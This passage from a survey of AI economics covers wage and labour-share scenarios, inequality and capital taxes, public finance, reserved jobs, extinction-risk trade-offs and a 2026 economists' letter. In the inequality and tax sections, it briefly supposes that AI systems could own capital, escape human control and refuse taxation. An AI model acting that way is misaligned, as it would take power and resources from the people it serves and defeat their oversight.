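| Part of that work fully automated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.3% | −0.3% |

The last row follows from the two above it. Workers as a group gain almost nothing in any scenario, because the labour share falls about as fast as output rises. In the substantial scenario, the average wage is 1.9 percent higher than without AI. It would be 5.5 percent higher if firms could rent extra capital at an unchanged price, but the price rises.

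The split between workers is much wider. In the extreme scenario, cognitive wages are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, and all other wages are 34 percent higher. Cheaper office work raises demand for the physical work that goes with it, but office workers cannot easily move into those jobs. In normal times, an unemployed person's search outside their own group is only 17 percent as effective as a search within it, and Korinek and colleagues lower this to 4 percent in the extreme scenario. Employers also cut pay slowly, so they lay off some workers instead, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In the model's long run, everyone earns the same wage. The large raise for workers such as electricians therefore depends on slow retraining and on the assumption that robots make no rapid progress before 2030.

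Automated research contributes very little in Korinek and colleagues' model, even in the extreme scenario. They fix research spending as a share of GDP, so research grows only as much as output does. When GDP is 32 percent higher, the stock of ideas is eventually about 10 percent higher, but this takes decades, and the gain by 2030 is 0.6 percent. New ideas also make workers more productive but don't improve AI, because the economists set AI's progress in advance. The model leaves out both feedback loops in Davidson and colleagues' model, one through better AI and the other through more compute, so the two papers reach opposite results even though Korinek co-wrote both. Korinek and colleagues call their own figure a likely lower bound.

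After several economists who reviewed the draft pressed the point, the model's scenarios came to include a rising return to capital and separate wages for the two groups. Anthropic lists other criticisms as unresolved. The model does not follow individual workers, so it gives only a rough picture of how much displacement harms them. It also leaves out the extra demand from building data centres. Some reviewers thought that the modest scenario understates effects already visible in the data, and some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Radiology supports this second criticism. Geoffrey Hinton advised in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones notes that there are now more of them and that they earn more, because reading scans is only one of their tasks.

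### Jobs, productivity and research in 2026

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the American evidence for the Federal Reserve in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, doing most of the analysis in June 2026. They find small and somewhat mixed effects on the labour market. They think most of the transition is still to come, but AI is having some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. Productivity growth has risen in recent years, mostly for reasons that predate generative AI.

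This is only weak support for Acemoglu, because the extreme scenario would also have produced almost nothing visible by now. Korinek and colleagues start all three scenarios from measurements for mid-2026, when AI affected about 14 percent of tasks and firms used it for about 10 percent of the work in those tasks, or 1.4 percent of all work. At the savings they assume, that raises the level of TFP by between 0.25 and 0.4 percent, which is hard to detect in national statistics. The 1.4 percent share would have to grow about twentyfold by 2030 to reach the extreme scenario.

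The speed of adoption is therefore better evidence on this dispute than productivity. Carollo and colleagues find that adoption is growing rapidly, although most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve, expect generative AI to raise productivity, partly by making research more efficient. They add that economies have historically been slow to absorb revolutionary technologies.

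The early-career findings are much better evidence about who loses than about how fast the economy will grow. When firms stop hiring junior workers, those workers' job prospects can worsen while total employment and output barely change. Korinek and colleagues cannot capture this in their model, because workers within each of its two groups are identical. They describe the evidence on starting wages in exposed occupations as mixed.

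AI's effect on the economy is easiest to see in investment. Spending on data centres has climbed sharply, and Davidson and colleagues' economic loop works only if people invest in more compute. But the prices of memory chips and some other inputs have also climbed, and Carollo and colleagues expect they may rise further while demand exceeds production capacity. Scarce chips slow the loop and, by making capital more expensive, also hold back wages.

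The evidence on research is more favourable to fast growth. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times more efficient each year. They also cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that new models can complete longer and longer software tasks. AI tools already appear to be speeding up research in general. Carollo and colleagues' examples include work on proteins and on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and the use of AI coding tools in AI research. This evidence bears directly on Davidson and colleagues' technological loop, and it makes the tiny research effect in the Anthropic scenarios look too low. It is much weaker evidence against Jones and Tonetti, whose most stubborn weak links are in hospitals, schools and building renovation.

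## Policy: redistribution, taxes, the pace of automation and extinction risk

If machines do most of the work, a family's income depends mainly on what it owns, and about a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that inequality could then grow without limit.

### Inequality without a ceiling

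Trammell and Patel revisit an argument that the French economist Thomas Piketty made in 2013. He argued that the rich save more of their income than other people and earn higher returns, so their share of all wealth keeps growing until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. Most economists rejected this as an account of the past, and so do Trammell and Patel. Extra capital was of little use without more workers to operate it, so as the rich accumulated capital, returns fell and wages rose, which limited the effect on inequality. But if machines can operate other machines, extra capital no longer needs extra workers, and this correction stops.

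Small differences in returns would then compound. If two families start with equal fortunes, and one fortune grows by 20 percent a year and the other by 15 percent, the first family is 8 times as rich as the second after 50 years and 70 times as rich after a century. Such a gap is plausible because many fast-growing companies are open only to large private investors. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital has risen from 8 to 19 percent since 2000.

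The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel think the figure for income might settle at about 0.95 after full automation if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. If the rich kept saving more or earning more, inequality would keep rising. Poor countries would also stop catching up, since they have grown quickly by giving modern equipment to underused workers.

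Like Piketty, Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, with particular attention to large inheritances. Taxing inheritances discourages saving less than taxing the living does, because about half of bequeathed wealth is money people did not live to spend. The tax would have to be global, because high returns would let investors shift their wealth to low-tax countries quickly. An investor who puts all new money into a low-tax country needs about a decade to have twice as much there as in a high-tax one at a 5 percent return, but a year or less at a 100 percent return. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth, and by more than it would today, because growth would depend directly on saving.

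Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that in the decades before full automation such a tax would hurt workers. Savers want a certain after-tax return. If a tax lowers it, they save less until capital is scarce enough to restore it. Workers then have less equipment and earn lower wages. Making the tax global would stop capital from moving abroad, but it wouldn't stop people from saving less. The objection is strong during the transition, when wages depend on investment keeping up with automation. It is much weaker after full automation, because in the simplest model of that economy wages no longer depend on the amount of capital.

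Albrecht also doubts that labour's share of income would fall to zero. For that to happen, capital would have to keep earning more than its depreciation plus the return savers require, however much of it accumulated. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want 3 percent, capital would have to earn more than 33 percent a year. But hardware loses value that quickly mainly because the same money soon buys something better, which also makes capital cheaper to accumulate. And even if capital's share stopped at 80 percent, its owners would still receive most income.

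A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay raised a different problem, that AI systems might come to own the capital themselves and the human share could fall to roughly zero. The commenter also doubted that democracy would survive to impose the tax. Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people could keep some political power through their ability to cause destruction, even when nobody needs their work. The commenter replied that this would give governments a reason to see large populations as a danger. Economic models cannot settle this dispute, but a capital tax would not help people who have lost control of the state.

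### A smaller share of a larger economy

A shrinking labour share does not have to make workers poorer. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, illustrates this with the extreme Anthropic scenario for 2030. If output without AI is 1, workers in that scenario get

0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60

which is what they would have earned without AI.

This is compatible with Trammell and Patel's concern about how far the richest pull away from everyone else. In Tabarrok's example, workers' income stays at 0.60 while capital owners' income rises from 0.40 to about 0.72.

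The calculation also uses a total, which hides the losses of cognitive workers. Restoring their total pay to what it would be without AI would cost about 9 percent of GDP. Korinek and colleagues say that compensation on this scale for technological change has no precedent. Tabarrok thinks the problem is smaller than it looks, because retiring accountants do not need to retrain and young people can choose nursing instead of accounting, though he admits that this does little by 2030.

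He would also move taxes from labour to consumption. At a labour share of 45 percent, workers eventually pay about 45 cents of each dollar that a consumption tax raises, so replacing a dollar of labour tax leaves them 55 cents better off. Shifting taxes worth 5 percent of GDP would save them 2.75 percent of GDP. But this relief is badly targeted, because electricians whose wages had risen would get it too, while an unemployed accountant would pay higher prices and have no wages on which to save tax. Tabarrok agrees that the unemployed would still need direct payments.

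The result also depends on the time horizon. When Tabarrok reran the published model over ten years, total labour income fell short only in the modest scenario. But that model automates only cognitive work, and in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, wages collapse despite much faster growth.

### What to tax when wages shrink

Most governments rely heavily on taxing work. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a fraction of output:

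maximum revenue = s / (1 + ε·s)

Here s is the labour share, and ε is the percentage by which people work more when they keep 1 percent more of their pay. If ε is 0.5, a tax on wages can raise at most 46 percent of output at today's labour share of 60 percent. American taxes of all kinds raise about 25 percent of GDP. If the labour share fell to about 29 percent, a tax on wages would need a rate of nearly 90 percent to raise that much, and below that share no rate would be enough.

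As labour income shrinks, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes. A 25 percent consumption tax takes a fifth of people's purchasing power, whether the money comes from wages, dividends or old savings, and whether they spend it now or in ten years. It therefore does not discourage saving, whereas a tax on the ordinary return to capital does, because it takes more the longer people wait to spend. In an economy without labour, a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a one-time tax on the wealth people already have. In theory, a government could make everyone's consumption nearly equal without slowing growth, by setting a high enough rate and paying the revenue out equally.

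In practice, high consumption tax rates encourage evasion and push people towards things governments can't tax. Washing dishes by hand, for example, becomes cheaper relative to using a dishwasher. If such problems limit the tax, Korinek and Lockwood would add some tax on capital income. They would also tax rents, meaning returns above what is needed to make someone invest or produce. Land, radio spectrum, unique datasets and monopolies can all earn rents, and taxing these does not reduce supply. But it is hard to tell a rent from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded. Trammell and Patel point out that natural resources also earn too small a share of income for a tax on them to do much about inequality.

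The same reasoning applies to the many proposals for taxing AI. A tax on AI output (tokens) or robot services that consumers buy is a consumption tax. At this stage, Korinek and Lockwood would mostly avoid taxing robots or compute that firms use in production, because such taxes discourage investment.

Their advice changes if AI systems, or a few owners who already have all they want, reinvest most of what they produce. Little of that output becomes human consumption, so a consumption tax would miss most of it. The government would then have to tax the AI systems' capital directly, balancing revenue now against leaving more capital to grow and be taxed later. In the simplest version of the model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4 percent. If people are less willing to postpone consumption and capital earns a net return of 20 percent,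 the best tax rate is about 11 percent.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, thinks the first of these changes would be less dramatic than it sounds. Most rich countries already have a value added tax, and American tax breaks for saving make the income tax resemble a consumption tax for most households. He worries more about displaced workers. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, everyone receives the same payment, but he doubts that a universal basic income would help societies adjust well and would prefer to subsidise work, including meaningful work that currently pays little. He also defends taxes on capital because he thinks they help people accept the economic system as legitimate. In his best objection, he asks why AI systems that humans no longer control would let anyone tax them. Korinek and Lockwood's tax on AI capital assumes that the government can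 still collect it.

In a note added to their essay, Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally, would be the efficient choice in a simple economy that runs on capital. They still prefer a progressive capital tax because ownership could otherwise keep concentrating, and political power with it. The choice between the two taxes depends partly on whether a government wants to spread consumption or ownership.

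### Reserving jobs and slowing automation

Instead of taxing the owners of machines, a government could keep some work for people. Korinek and Suh consider "nostalgic jobs", such as priest or judge, that a society reserves for humans even when machines could do them. They find that enough of these jobs can keep labour scarce and wages growing after full automation becomes possible. Slowing automation on the way to AGI can also bring workers large gains, but the economy gives up a growing fraction of its output.

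Their model's equations, which produced the earlier table of outputs and wages, illustrate the trade-off. Suppose there is one unit of labour and machines do every task that is not reserved.

| Tasks reserved for people | Output with capital 9 | Wage with capital 9 | Output with capital 99 | Wage with capital 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 55 | 30 |
| 25% | 8 | 4 | 15 | 13 |

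With 9 units of capital, reserving a quarter of tasks for workers quadruples the wage and reduces output by a fifth. With 99 units, the same rule reduces output by 85 percent, because the reserved tasks have become weak links. Workers also earn less than they would if only a tenth of tasks were reserved. A fixed rule that suits a moderately rich economy can therefore be far too strict for a very rich one. The actual loss of output would probably be larger, since reserving tasks lowers the return on capital and people would invest less.

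On paper, redistribution leaves more for everyone else than reserving jobs for people does. With 99 units of capital and full automation, a government could give workers 30 and leave 70 for everyone else. If it reserved a tenth of tasks for people instead, workers would also earn about 30, but only 25 would be left. The case for reserving jobs has to rest on something this calculation omits, such as the value of having a human judge or doubt that governments would keep making the payments. A country that reserved jobs on its own might also lose investment to countries that automated everything.

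### Growth against the risk of extinction

All these policies assume that people survive the arrival of advanced AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. In his simple model, each further year of using AI raises consumption by a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. The best policy is to use AI until

v = g / δ

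where v is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption per person. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption.

Suppose AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk of extinction each year. Then g/δ is 10, and people should use AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and v rises by the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption grows. To raise v by 4, consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years at 10 percent growth, and the chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

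If risk aversion is 2 instead of 1 (the value for log utility), well-being has an upper limit and v rises much faster, following v = 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today. It reaches 10 when consumption is 57 percent higher, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, g/δ is only 5, below today's v of 6, so it is best to stop immediately whether risk aversion is 1 or 2.

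Jones calls his two values for the risk "completely made up", and his results are useful mainly for showing which factors matter. Doubling a small and poorly known risk changes the answer from 40 years to none. Infinite wealth matters surprisingly little. In a second model, people either accept or refuse a one-time risk, and those with a risk aversion of 2 would accept at most a 7 percent chance of extinction in return for unlimited consumption.

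Longer lives are an exception. If AI also halves the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, the acceptable one-time risk at 10 percent growth rises from about 5 to 29 percent. Most of that 29 percent comes from longer lives rather than greater wealth. Jones discounts future well-being by 1 percent a year on top of the death rate, so the total discount falls from 2 to 1.5 percent and the future becomes a third more valuable. A 25 percent risk of losing that future would cancel the gain. Extra consumption accounts for the remaining few percentage points.

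*'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs*, a commentary for effective altruists, objects that the simple model allows no growth without AI. Including it weakens the case for accepting a high risk. If the economy would grow by 2 percent a year anyway, AI adds only 8 percentage points, and the ratio of benefit to risk falls from 10 to 8. With log utility, people should then stop using AI when consumption is about 7 times today's level instead of 55. The objection applies less to Jones's second model, which already includes 2 percent growth without AI. In that model, people with nearly log utility would still accept a one-time risk of 35 percent for 10 percent growth.

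The commentary also considers a pause to work on safety, which Jones leaves out. He acknowledges that his calculation is also limited because it treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept only a lower risk than he calculates to be acceptable.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per capita. He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent and gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response.

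In Jones's baseline, there is a 1 percent risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. When Jones varies the assumptions in 10 million simulations, the best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP and is at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. These calculations do not include the welfare of future generations.

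In 33 percent of the runs, however, the best amount to spend is zero, because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. If spending were only a fifth as effective as in the baseline, even a 1 percent risk would not justify any spending. Jones has no data on effectiveness and assumes a wide range. The paper makes a good case that people should pay a lot for safety measures that work, but it gives no evidence that measures worth 8 percent of GDP exist.

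### The July 2026 letter

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues released the statement "We Must Act Now" on 13 July 2026. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed too. The signatories warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with large-scale job losses as well as higher living standards. They ask leaders to build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people and benefiting society.

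The letter is four sentences long and names no specific tax, benefit or safety measure, so people who disagree about the other policies in this section could sign it.

Economists disagree about whether policy can steer AI towards complementing workers. Korinek and Lockwood report research by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in which taxes on labour-replacing technology can push firms to develop tools that help workers instead. These taxes stop working once labour has lost most of its value. Trammell and Patel consider such steering hopeless as a permanent policy because replacing workers becomes ever more profitable as long as wages keep rising.
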